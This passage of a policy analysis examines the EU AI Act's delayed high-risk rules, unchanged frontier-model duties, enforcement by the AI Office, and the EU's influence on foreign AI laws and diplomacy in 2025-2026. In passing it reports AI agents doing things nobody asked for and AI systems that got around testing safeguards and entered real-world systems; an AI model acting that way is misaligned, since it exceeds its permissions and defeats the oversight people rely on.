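In July 2024 Meta also kept its models that can process images out of the EU, complaining of unpredictable regulation. The dispute was again mainly about training on personal data. All these decisions came before the duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, so they are not evidence of what those duties do. Anthropic's 2026 restrictions on Claude Mythos applied everywhere, so they do not count as an EU delay.

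The delays hurt European companies that want to use the products, but they give European developers of rival products a few months with less competition.

### Uncertainty and overlapping laws

Industry's best reply is that compliance estimates leave out the products companies decide not to build because of the rules. Suppose 100 companies each plan an AI product with an expected profit of €500,000, and complying costs €10,000. If ten of them give up because they cannot work out which rules apply, Europe loses €5 million in expected profit, while the other 90 pay €0.9 million in compliance costs. An estimate like the Commission's includes only the €0.9 million.

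Bonefeld-Dahl gives the example of a factory where animals kept triggering the light barriers at night, stopping the machines. The manufacturer developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, but dropped the project after looking at the AI Act's requirements, from technical documentation to penetration testing. It is reasonable to regulate a camera that controls whether a machine stops for a person, though a workable standard might have saved the project.

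Companies also report similar problems outside of lobbying. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. Most participants supported the Act's aims. Some described duplicate paperwork, sceptical investors, or companies avoiding high-risk products, while others saw compliance as a competitive advantage. An earlier white paper from the same project, *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), concluded that the AI Act "is not the main obstacle" and that companies struggle most when several EU laws, such as the AI Act and the rules on medical devices, cover the same product. The German AI Association supported the work, and 15 interviews are too few to establish how common these experiences are.

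The Commission's own, larger consultations supported the same conclusion. In its survey, 75% of companies complained of ambiguous requirements or missing guidance. Among small firms, 30% did not know whether or how the Act applied to them, and 12% mentioned a lack of resources.

The Digital Omnibus addresses some of the overlap through the waivers for regulated products, which the Commission must specify by August 2027, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Manufacturers want much more. Orgalim, the federation of European engineering and technology industries, complained in its *Simplification Report* (2026) that the EU still adds regulatory costs faster than it removes them.

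But the AI Act accounts for a small part of companies' regulatory costs, even by industry's estimates. DIGITALEUROPE puts the cost of complying with it at €3.3 billion a year and the cost of cybersecurity law at €60.2 billion.

The argument from uncertainty also applies differently to frontier models. Bonefeld-Dahl warns that a carmaker whose employees create 300 small AI apps a week might have to document each one as a new model. But the carmaker would become a provider only if it used a third of the computing power that went into the original model, and an office app will never come near that. Frontier developers already have, in the Code, the instructions that makers of high-risk systems lack. Scrapping the Code while Article 55 stayed in force would leave these developers less certain of what the law requires.

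### What relaxing the frontier rules could gain

Based on the estimate for Heron, evaluations and reports would cost about €53 million a year worldwide if 15 companies each released one new top model a year. Two European developers would account for €7 million of that. Most of the money saved by dropping the duties would go to American labs. These labs would gain nothing relative to each other and slightly more than Mistral in total. Relaxed rules might also reassure investors, as the executives who asked for a pause claimed, but Mistral's funding round suggests that the duties were not keeping investors away.

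The total cost would rise if the threshold stayed at 10^25 while training got cheaper, because more models would exceed it. With 200 such models a year, the same calculation gives €700 million. Much of that would go to testing models well behind the frontier, and European companies would pay more of it. The Commission can prevent this by raising the threshold, without changing Article 55.

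## Whether the retreat was in words or in law

The EU did not relax the duties on frontier models, and it had little to gain from doing so. By the autumn of 2026, however, both critics and supporters of the AI Act were describing a retreat from AI regulation. They disagreed about whether the EU had given up protections, moved some dates or become afraid to use its own law.

### Four readings

Campaign groups think the EU has been dismantling protections. In September 2025, two months before the Commission proposed any delay, a group of them told von der Leyen that her "simplification" really meant "deregulation" (Jahangir, 2025, *State of the Union 2025*). A year later, Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory accused the Commission of teaming up with the technology industry to deregulate (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*).

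Their best argument is about systems that reach the market before the new dates. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned in April that some sensitive systems could escape the high-risk rules permanently, because those rules are not retroactive. People whose loan or job applications go through such a system would then never get the rules' protection. The argument is weaker for police forces and other public authorities, whose systems must comply eventually.

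The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) objected to a substantive change in the Digital Omnibus proposal. Article 77 of the AI Act lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents about high-risk systems. The proposal would have required them to go through market surveillance authorities. IHREC's *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment* warned that this could cause delays and refusals. The letter concerned the proposal, not the final law.

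The Commission and the Parliament's majority say that they simplified the AI Act and kept it intact. The European Parliament described the changes as help for companies that preserves the Act's main provisions and risk-based approach. The law firm Kennedys made the case more fully in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, arguing that the proposal changed only timing and procedure and left the categories of AI systems and the substantive duties alone. The AI changes were also a small part of a wider programme. In her September *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) said that 12 omnibus proposals were cutting administrative burdens by about €17 billion a year. The Commission's highest estimate for the AI changes, €433 million, is about 2.5% of that.

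This reading fits the proposal better than the resulting law. The legislators later narrowed the definition of a safety component and removed most machinery from the Act's direct scope. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) also describes the Commission's new power to limit the Act's requirements for regulated products. The Commission can use this power without new legislation from the Parliament and the Council, so the Act's reach may shrink further.

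Raposo thinks the changes were mostly cosmetic. In her view the Act's problems come from its design, so more time will not solve them. The same standards are supposed to work for hospitals, police forces and schools, but a standard that suits one sector may mean little in another. Few inspection bodies are qualified to check a product under several EU laws at once. A company that could not comply in 2026 may still be unable to in December 2027, and prolonged uncertainty favours competitors that can afford more lawyers. She makes an exception for the ban on sexual deepfake tools, which she considers a good rule that closes a gap.

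People with different politics have made similar complaints. The Good Lobby, a nonprofit that helps citizens' groups to lobby, argues that a delay is not a solution and that the Digital Omnibus may have complicated matters further. Silicon Continent, a newsletter that favors much less regulation, complained in *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a year after Draghi's report, that omnibus bills extend deadlines without reopening the substance of EU law. University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* offers a reason for this pattern. The researchers call the Act a "rigidity trap" because the rules took so long to negotiate that they are hard to change, though not hard to remove.

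Raposo wrote in September, a month before the first harmonised standard appeared. If the others follow by the end of 2027, the delay will have helped companies. She also objects that only a few frontier developers can say with confidence whether a model exceeds 10^25 operations. That matters little while the rule is aimed at those developers.

The New York Times gave the most pessimistic account on 27 September 2026. According to Uuk's summary, Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang conducted more than 20 interviews and found that the AI Act, once a blueprint for other countries, had become a cautionary tale. Fears about competitiveness had slowed its implementation, and shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement. Von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more, because doing so might hurt Europe if other countries did not follow.

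This account's strength is that it explains how a law can lose force while its text stays the same, if the people in charge are afraid to use it. It is also the reading most relevant to frontier AI. But it treats problems with different causes as one. For example, the exemption for testing, which the article mentions in connection with the Hugging Face break-in, dates from 2024, before the competitiveness turn.

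### Words, law and practice by instrument

Each reading is right about part of the EU's policy. Campaigners are mostly referring to the high-risk rules, while the New York Times was writing about enforcement.

| Instrument | What politicians said | Change in law | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | The Commission saw "no foreseeable agreement" | Withdrawal of a proposal; existing law stayed | Victims still depend on national law and, for newer products, the revised Product Liability Directive |
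| High-risk rules | "There is no pause" in July 2025; a proposal for a delay in November | Later dates, narrower scope for products, new bans on sexual deepfake tools | Requirements not yet in force; more systems exempt |
| Article 55 duties | Draghi criticised the computing threshold; executives asked for a two-year pause | None | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Code of Practice | Virkkunen promised no "extra burden" | The Commission can no longer give a code general validity | Most large American labs signed; Meta and leading Chinese labs did not |
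| AI Office enforcement | Regnier threatened recalls in extreme cases | Same powers over models, new ones over some AI systems | Requests to more than 30 companies; no known evaluation, order or fine |
| Safety summits | The Paris statement left out the Bletchley warning of catastrophic harm | None, since the statement was not binding | No progress in Paris on shared risk thresholds |

Executives attacked the Article 55 duties and the high-risk rules in the same letter, but legislators changed only the high-risk rules. The harshness of the criticism was therefore a poor guide to what legislators would do. In enforcement, by contrast, officials sounded stricter than they were acting, threatening recalls while the AI Office was still collecting answers.

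### How talk could weaken a rule

Political talk can affect behaviour even if no law changes. Suppose a small company that makes hiring software is deciding in July 2025 whether to set up the quality management system that the AI Act will require from August 2026. The CEPS study put the upkeep of such a system at €71,400 a year, so waiting would save the company about €95,000 if the EU delayed the rule by 16 months. Suppose also that if it waited and no delay came, it would pay €100,000 extra for a rush job. Waiting then has the lower expected cost if the company thinks a delay is at least slightly more likely than not.

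A letter from the heads of more than 40 large companies can make a delay seem more likely, and so can a Commission statement that it is open to a pause. If enough companies then put off preparing, their lack of preparation becomes another argument for a delay.

It is hard to tell how many companies did this. Small firms had other reasons to hold back, since the standards did not exist and many did not know whether the Act applied to them. Companies that had clear instructions went ahead despite the political signals. Mistral, for example, signed the Code of Practice soon after asking for a pause. By August 2026, more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, had signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Signing a code is easier than following it, but companies that expected the rules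 to disappear would have had less reason to sign. This suggests that missing guidance held companies back more than political signals did, although the signatories include some of the world's richest companies and the hiring-software firm may behave differently.

### National authorities

National governments were also slow. Each had to tell the Commission by 2 August 2025 which authority would be its single contact point for the AI Act, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites.

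The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, so the proposal cannot explain why at least 19 governments missed a deadline in August. The Commission's statement in June that it was open to a pause might have played a part. But governments often miss EU deadlines anyway, and they had to find money and specialists for a new task. Hacker and colleagues treated the late authorities as a practical problem and noted that the division of work between national and European bodies was still unclear in several areas.

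After November the political explanation is more plausible. A ministry already running late now had reason to believe that its authority would have no high-risk rules to enforce in August 2026. Legislators also cited the late authorities as a reason for the delay, so governments got more time partly because they had missed their deadline. The figure of eight is a rough measure, since a country may have a capable authority it has not notified, or may have notified one with no staff.

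The effect is small for frontier models, because the AI Office supervises them, but larger for products built on those models. If a water company's AI agent fails, for example, a national authority will have to find out why.

### Standards bodies and the AI Office

The standards bodies missed their first deadline in April 2025, before the campaign to stop the clock began. Raposo's point about sectors is a simpler explanation for the delay than politics, since experts will need longer to agree on one text for both medicine and law enforcement than to write one for medicine alone.

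The Commission's original proposal tied the start date of companies' duties to the standards, which could have slowed work on the standards further. Companies supply many of the experts who write standards, and every month of disagreement on a committee would have postponed their employers' duties, up to the final deadline. The Parliament and the Council removed this incentive by choosing fixed dates.

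Evidence on the AI Office is mixed. According to Mätzler, it sent its first formal requests three weeks after it got its powers, which suggests it was not afraid to use them. The Commission also appears to expect the postponed rules to take effect. Uuk reports that in November 2026 it published a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out from 2 December 2027, and asked for comments by 15 January.

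The MEPs Benifei and Voss were less satisfied. Benifei complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, and wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Voss said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast developments. However, the Office had no enforcement powers over model providers when OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and its safety unit is still small.

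A timid regulator and an overworked one look similar from the outside, but they should differ in which cases they leave alone. An office short of specialists would put off evaluating models, which takes months, but it could still open proceedings where companies had published much of the evidence. If the Commission lets the OpenAI and Anthropic cases lapse without opening proceedings or explaining why, fear of Washington will become a more convincing explanation for its inaction than it is now.

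### From Paris to Dublin

*The Washington Effect*, a paper from the American think tank CEPA, described the Commission that took office in late 2024 as committed, "unlike its predecessor", to competitiveness and simplification, although von der Leyen led both Commissions. At the Paris summit in February 2025, she still defended the AI Act but promised to cut red tape, and Virkkunen reassured companies about the Code.

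Competitiveness dominated the following year. Von der Leyen (2025) opened *2025 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* with a Europe "in a fight" for its future, and called European AI essential to the continent's independence. On 11 February 2026, a year to the day after her speech in Paris, she told MEPs that competitiveness had been at the top of the agenda "from day one" (von der Leyen, 2026, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the European Parliament plenary debate*). She presented economic strength as the foundation of Europe's security and even of its democracies.

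In the summer, Virkkunen began to talk about the dangers of AI. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, she said that advanced AI could produce a working cyberattack tool in minutes or hours. She noted that a major software vulnerability can cost more than €1 million on the grey market, while an AI model needs only computing power to find one. On 25 August, the day after the AI Office sent its first requests, The Express Tribune's *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (2026) reported her warning that people could lose control of AI.

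Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* at the end of September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for. OpenAI had also paused training for the second time since July.

The clearest change came in von der Leyen's State of the Union speech on 16 September. According to Soares and Jahangir, she warned of hacking on an unprecedented scale and of models that improve themselves. She said that if the heads of leading AI companies wanted to slow down on such models, the EU should be equally clear. She called the AI Act a crucial part of the guardrails and announced she would bring the main labs together to discuss how to "pace the frontier", or control how quickly the most advanced models progress.

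Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, complained that von der Leyen had copied the phrase almost wholesale from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) cautiously describes the purpose of the meeting as discussing how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts". This would let the labs set the pace without creating any new duty.

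The speech also made an economic argument that helps explain the change of tone. Von der Leyen said that Europe did not have to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. If Europe mainly expects to use other countries' models in its factories and hospitals, slower progress at the frontier hurts Europe less than it hurts the United States, and an accident that makes people reluctant to use AI hurts Europe more. Frontier safety is then compatible with competitiveness. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface saw a weakness in this plan, because frontier expertise builds on itself and Europe needs enough of it to evaluate the systems it buys.

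Virkkunen defended enforcement with similar reasoning. She spoke in Dublin on 14 October at a summit whose theme was "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness", according to Digital Watch's *Dublin International AI Summit to spotlight Europe’s AI ambitions*. She said AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", according to a Euronews report quoted by Bot Mutiny. The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026) reports that she also argued that hacking and rogue AI undermine trust in the technology. Von der Leyen had likewise told the Paris summit that safety was in the interest of business, but Virkkunen began with the safety half of the argument.

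### What the incidents changed

The break-ins did not lead the Commission to reverse any of the legal changes made in the competitiveness turn. It has not proposed to restore the old dates for high-risk systems, and it answered demands for a new liability law by pointing to existing ones. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026) reports Virkkunen's confidence in the current rules, which is also an argument against closing the gap for models still in testing. In the State of the Union speech itself, von der Leyen asked national governments for a pact against "gold-plating", the habit of adding national requirements to EU rules.

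National leaders also kept competitiveness first. The agenda for their first AI summit, in Dublin on 13 November, covered funding, red tape and guardrails (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*). The leaders heard briefings from Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who warns that AI could escape human control.

The summit also showed that much of the competitiveness turn was itself only words. According to Stanciuc, the gigafactories had yet to take off because governments were arguing over competitiveness spending in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. By then the EU had delayed the high-risk rules, at no cost to its budget, but had not delivered the gigafactories.

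The incidents affected practice more than law. The AI Office would have received its powers in August 2026 anyway, and would probably have begun with questions about documents. Because of the break-ins, it also questioned two leading labs about their agents. In November, according to Uuk, it gave the forum that advises it on the Act an overview of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. These frontier safety topics had been far from the centre of the Paris agenda.

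The competitiveness turn weakened little of the law on frontier AI. It mainly reduced the attention and resources behind the rules, and the incidents restored the attention. Whether the resources return depends on the same budget talks that are delaying the gigafactories. Uuk also thinks Brussels still lacks clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a plan for a system that nobody can show to be under human control.

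## The effect on the EU's influence over AI rules abroad

Most developers of frontier AI are American or Chinese, so the EU's frontier safety agenda depends partly on what companies and governments do outside Europe. EU laws have often changed behaviour far beyond the EU's borders. The New York Times described the AI Act as a blueprint that became a cautionary tale, which implies that the EU lost some of this influence when it delayed its rules.

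### How EU rules spread

Anu Bradford, a Columbia law professor, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's influence over rules abroad. She wrote that companies may apply EU rules worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper than two, and that governments may copy EU rules into their own law.

Bradford gave five conditions for the company route:

- The market is too large for companies to abandon.
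- The regulator has the expertise and the powers to enforce its rules.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a company that follows them usually satisfies the others too.
- The rules apply to something that cannot move away. A lab can relocate its headquarters, but its European customers stay where they are.
- Companies find it impractical or expensive to make separate versions for separate markets.

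Frontier models meet some of these conditions better than others. Suppose a lab sells Heron, the imaginary model from the discussion of the Code, in Europe and the United States. The lab tests Heron for hacking skills once, before release, and the results hold for every customer. It also has only one set of parameters to protect from thieves. EU standards for testing and security should therefore spread abroad easily through companies. Incident reporting is unlikely to spread this way, because the lab can choose to report only to the AI Office. The lab can also delay Heron's launch in Europe, as Apple and Meta did with some of their products. The EU's capacity for enforcement is weak, with about 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

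Governments also copy EU rules because a ready-made text saves them work, and because companies that already comply may lobby for the same rules at home so that local competitors bear the same costs. The GDPR gives governments a further reason, since a country whose data protection law the Commission judges adequate can receive personal data from Europe without further safeguards. The AI Act offers no comparable reward for copying Article 55, which made copying less likely from the start.

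In 2022, before the Act had a chapter on general-purpose models, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI studied whether it would spread beyond the EU. They expected parts of it to spread both through companies and through foreign governments, and thought large American firms with high-risk systems were the most likely to apply EU rules abroad. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution expected a more limited effect, because many high-risk systems serve only local users. If Siegmann and Anderljung were right, the high-risk rules that the EU postponed were the ones most likely to spread through companies.

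### What a loss of influence would look like

The argument that the EU loses influence by retreating from its AI rules is about expectations. A company that expects the rules to be delayed has less reason to redesign its products around them. A minister in another country who proposes a similar law has to explain why the EU postponed its own, and opponents can argue that even the EU had second thoughts.

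If the AI Act lost influence abroad, labs would drop practices they had adopted because of the Code, or keep them only in Europe. Foreign lawmakers would shelve their bills, citing the EU's delay. Other governments would show less interest in EU proposals for international rules.

If the EU's delay to its AI rules weakened its influence abroad, the losses would have to begin after the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. A bill that failed before then failed for another reason. The losses should also be greater for rules on high-risk systems, which the EU postponed, than for rules on frontier models, which it kept.

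### The labs' safety frameworks

Labs were writing safety frameworks before the Code existed. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. The companies' promises at the Seoul summit made frameworks an industry norm, and the Code's drafters then turned that norm into detailed commitments. Much of the overlap that the Oxford Martin researchers found between the Code and company practice therefore exists because the drafters copied what labs were already doing.

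Google DeepMind's framework is the best candidate for a company safety framework that the Code influenced. In September 2025, less than two months after Google signed the Code, the lab added harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four mandatory risks, to those it tracks. Google attributed the change to its own research, and the timing fits either explanation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the main risks in its framework that April. It has since signed the Code, so it has to assess manipulation for the AI Office regardless of what its public framework covers.

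Public documents are a poor guide to the Code's effect because the Code requires signatories to publish no more than summaries of their frameworks. California's law, by contrast, requires publication, and in December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework written for it. Counting citations would therefore make California look more influential than it is.

In February 2026, while the Code was in force, Anthropic loosened its safety policy by dropping its promise to hold back models whenever its safeguards fell short. It attributed this partly to a political climate that favoured competitiveness and to the lack of US federal progress on safety. The Code did not prevent the change, although Anthropic must still meet its commitments under it. The EU's delay to its high-risk rules probably did not prompt the change, since the company's complaint was about Washington and the delayed rules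 are not aimed at catastrophic risk.

Washington also caused the sharpest split between markets in 2026. In June, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the American government demanded on security grounds that the company bar foreigners from using them. Anthropic closed access to both models, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), a Danish news report. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, a former central banker, compared dependence on a few powerful models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis (The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*).

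Bradford's theory assumes that companies can and want to sell in Europe. The EU's strongest threat against a lab is to take its model off the European market, but that threat has no force if another government has already done so. Von der Leyen responded by asking for access. At the G7 summit in Évian that month, she said it was in both sides' interest that Europeans "can safely use the best AI models", as Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* reported. The block no longer applied to everyone by September, when ENISA was testing Mythos 5. But a regulator that worries about losing a model is badly placed to threaten a recall, and this weakness is unrelated to the competitiveness turn.

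### Frontier laws in California, New York and South Korea

California, New York and South Korea have adopted binding safety rules for the most powerful models since the AI Act entered into force. The table compares their rules with the EU's.

| | EU | California | New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, with the Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Basic Act |
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
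| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | None |
| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office; public summary if necessary | Published | Published | Risk management, with results sent to the ministry |
| First report of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days (Code) | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | No fixed deadline |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 30 million won (under €20,000) |
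| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2026; fines at least a year later |

All four laws make developers assess severe risks systematically, and all but South Korea's set deadlines for reporting incidents. Despite these similarities, the thresholds suggest that California, New York and South Korea drew on President Biden's executive order of October 2023 rather than the EU's law. The order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, but all three chose the same number. No scientific finding favours exactly 10^26, so its use in three laws is good evidence that the drafters took it from the order. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations has extra safety duties in the EU but none under the other three laws.

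California's rules also have local origins. State legislators passed an earlier frontier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, two months before the first draft of the Code. SB 53 kept the idea of written safety plans but dropped the stricter parts. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she credited California's framework, rather than EU rules, as its basis and said the act created a common benchmark for the leading technology states. SB 53 still leaves room for European influence because it requires developers to explain how they take account of international standards.

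South Korea's AI Basic Act is the closest to a copy of the EU's AI Act. Parliament passed it in December 2024, less than five months after the EU's law entered into force, and the government presented it as the world's second comprehensive AI law after the EU's. Like the AI Act, it combines rules for sensitive uses with separate duties for the most powerful models. In November 2025, the government announced that it would delay fines for at least a year. It was not following the Commission's example, because the Commission proposed its own delay shortly afterwards, but it may have noticed the European campaign for a pause.

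Other governments went ahead with frontier AI laws as the EU retreated, which suggests that the retreat did not discourage them. California adopted its law in September 2025, after the European executives' letter. New York followed a month after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, and South Korea's law took effect on schedule in January 2026. The bigger sign of weak influence is that these lawmakers seem to have borrowed little from the EU in the first place.

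The EU's law is still the only one with serious penalties. For the largest labs, the maximum fine in Europe is hundreds of times California's maximum per violation. The American states rely mostly on publicity and lawsuits by their attorneys general. If the Commission imposed fines, labs would have a reason to apply European practice everywhere, even if no other government copied Article 55.

### Proposals in Congress

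In September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill for a permanent AI Safety Board in the US Commerce Department, which would set enforceable standards. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, the bill allows penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that maximum, a year-long violation would cost about $91 million, far more than under California's law but less than the EU's maximum for a large lab.

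A draft that circulated in the House of Representatives in June, by contrast, would suspend state laws on AI development for three years while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. The suspension would probably cover the frontier rules of California and New York. Unless Congress replaced them, the AI Act would then be the only binding frontier law with large fines that applied to American labs. The EU could therefore gain influence over these companies because of a decision in Washington.

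Neither text was law by early December. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) forecasts that the Democratic victory in the November congressional elections won't end the patchwork of state laws, but could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe.

American opponents of regulation have used Europe as a bad example for years, usually complaining that its rules are too strict. Vance made that case in Paris in February 2025, nine months before the Commission proposed any delay. The delay gives these critics a new argument, that Europeans themselves now regret their law, but it also removes part of their original complaint.

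### The fate of high-risk laws elsewhere

If the delay weakened the EU's influence abroad, the effect would most likely appear in other jurisdictions' laws on high-risk systems. Several of these had run into trouble before the Commission's proposal, so the proposal cannot explain those setbacks. Canada's AI bill, which had a class of "high-impact" systems, lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in March 2025. Colorado, the first American state to pass a broad law of this kind, postponed it in August 2025 from February to June 2026.

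Lawmakers in these places shared many of the Europeans' worries about costs to companies and falling behind in AI. Those worries led to the delay in Brussels and were already weakening similar laws abroad. Copying continued after the Commission proposed to postpone its high-risk rules. Three weeks later, in December 2025, Vietnam's National Assembly passed a law that sorts AI systems by risk. One case proves little, and governments that quietly decide not to start drafting leave no record. But no prominent foreign lawmaker is known to have abandoned a bill because of the EU's delay.

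### Diplomacy before the break-ins

The EU's diplomacy on AI safety also weakened in 2025, as did other governments'. The G7 leaders made 47 commitments on AI at their June summit in Kananaskis, Canada, but the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto found that only eight recognised any risks. The group described this as a deliberate move away from the emphasis of the 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Canada. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* criticises governments more broadly for turning from multilateral safety work to national plans, citing the British and American action plans and the EU's AI Continent plan.

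The EU was therefore part of a general retreat, and the Paris summit that February had shown how little support there was for stronger measures. Even if the Commission had pressed for shared risk thresholds that year, it would still have faced an American government that refused to sign the summit's much milder declaration.

The subject came up again at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, just after the loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had shown members other than the United States how much they depended on American models. The leaders promised closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. They also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to American models.

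Heads of several AI companies attended, and Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a forum where countries could set common standards, according to Hemmadi (2026). Carney compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 crisis. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, described a consensus on aligning standards "between the democracies". This left China out, and *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a Brookings briefing published the next month, covered the resulting split.

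Canada later proposed a Technology Stability Board. The similarly named Financial Stability Board has no legal power over its members, which are finance ministries, central banks and regulators. They agree standards and review how well each member applies them. An AI version could agree how to test a model like Heron for hacking skills and check whether the AI Office and its foreign counterparts use the test properly, but it could not stop Heron's release. According to Uuk, the open letter to the European Council in November asked the EU to support the Canadian plan, so at least some campaigners thought the EU should back an institution proposed by another country instead of designing its own.

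### The call for control

The break-ins that became public in July 2026 gave AI safety diplomacy a new subject. In her State of the Union speech on 16 September, von der Leyen promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). The next day, Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) raised doubts about her plan to pace frontier AI models.

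Five days after the speech, Norway and Finland published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It begins with AI systems that got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems, and it makes three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and help countries in every region obtain the expertise to evaluate models.
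- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The first two requests are close to the EU's rules. Article 55 already requires testing and incident reports, while outside evaluation is in the voluntary Code. By signing, von der Leyen endorsed an international commitment to independent testing that goes further than EU law. The text does not mention the AI Act. The leaders may have avoided it to attract countries that dislike EU law, or they may not have seen it as the obvious starting point.

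The first signatories were 20 countries and the Commission. Eight of the countries were EU members, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, and the others included Australia, Kenya, Singapore and Türkiye. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later and noted that the United States, China, the UK, Japan and India were missing. By early November about 30 countries had signed, according to *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026), a report on the Slovak news site Teraz.sk that was mainly about Norway's request that the EU concentrate on concrete results in AI.

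Norway, which is not an EU member, and Finland took the initiative, and the EU added signatures. This fits the argument that the EU has lost its lead, although the UK, not the EU, started the series of safety summits in 2023, before the competitiveness turn. The EU has been strongest at making binding law for its own market, and its member governments still run much of their own foreign policy. In the October debate, the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to do more and asked for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" with binding rules for the United States and China, which would build on the Hiroshima Process, the G7's earlier work on AI, according to Soares. The Parliament's constitutional affairs committee had already backed an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation.

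Síkela, who spoke for the Commission in that debate, was more modest. He listed the existing forums, from the G7 and G20 to the network of national AI safety institutes, and said the EU wanted to advance joint work on model evaluation, verification and peer review.

### Rival arrangements

American companies and the American government had their own plans for AI rules. In mid-September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises brokers in the United States. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority can fine its members, and a federal agency oversees it. Without government oversight, an AI version would leave the companies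 to supervise themselves.

At the end of the month Trump presented an accord with technology companies. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) mainly criticizes the accord for letting AI developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Euronews contrasts it with EU law in the title of its article, *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). The accord competes directly with the Brussels effect. Labs that have made a deal with their own president can present European requirements as excessive, and Trump can treat European enforcement as an attack on the accord.

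Emmanuel Macron tried to include AI companies in an international text, the Paris Call for AI safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it in November and promised mechanisms to shut models down (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). CeSIA, the French group that co-wrote the open letter to the European Council, said the call "lacks teeth". The text, which the Élysée published on 9 November, treats the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global" (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). It also says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

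France hosted the 2025 summit that pushed safety aside, so the new text is a clear change of emphasis in the same city within two years. Like the 2025 statement, it is weak because nobody can enforce it. The British government, which had not joined the September call, wants to take international AI standards to the G20 when it chairs the group in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

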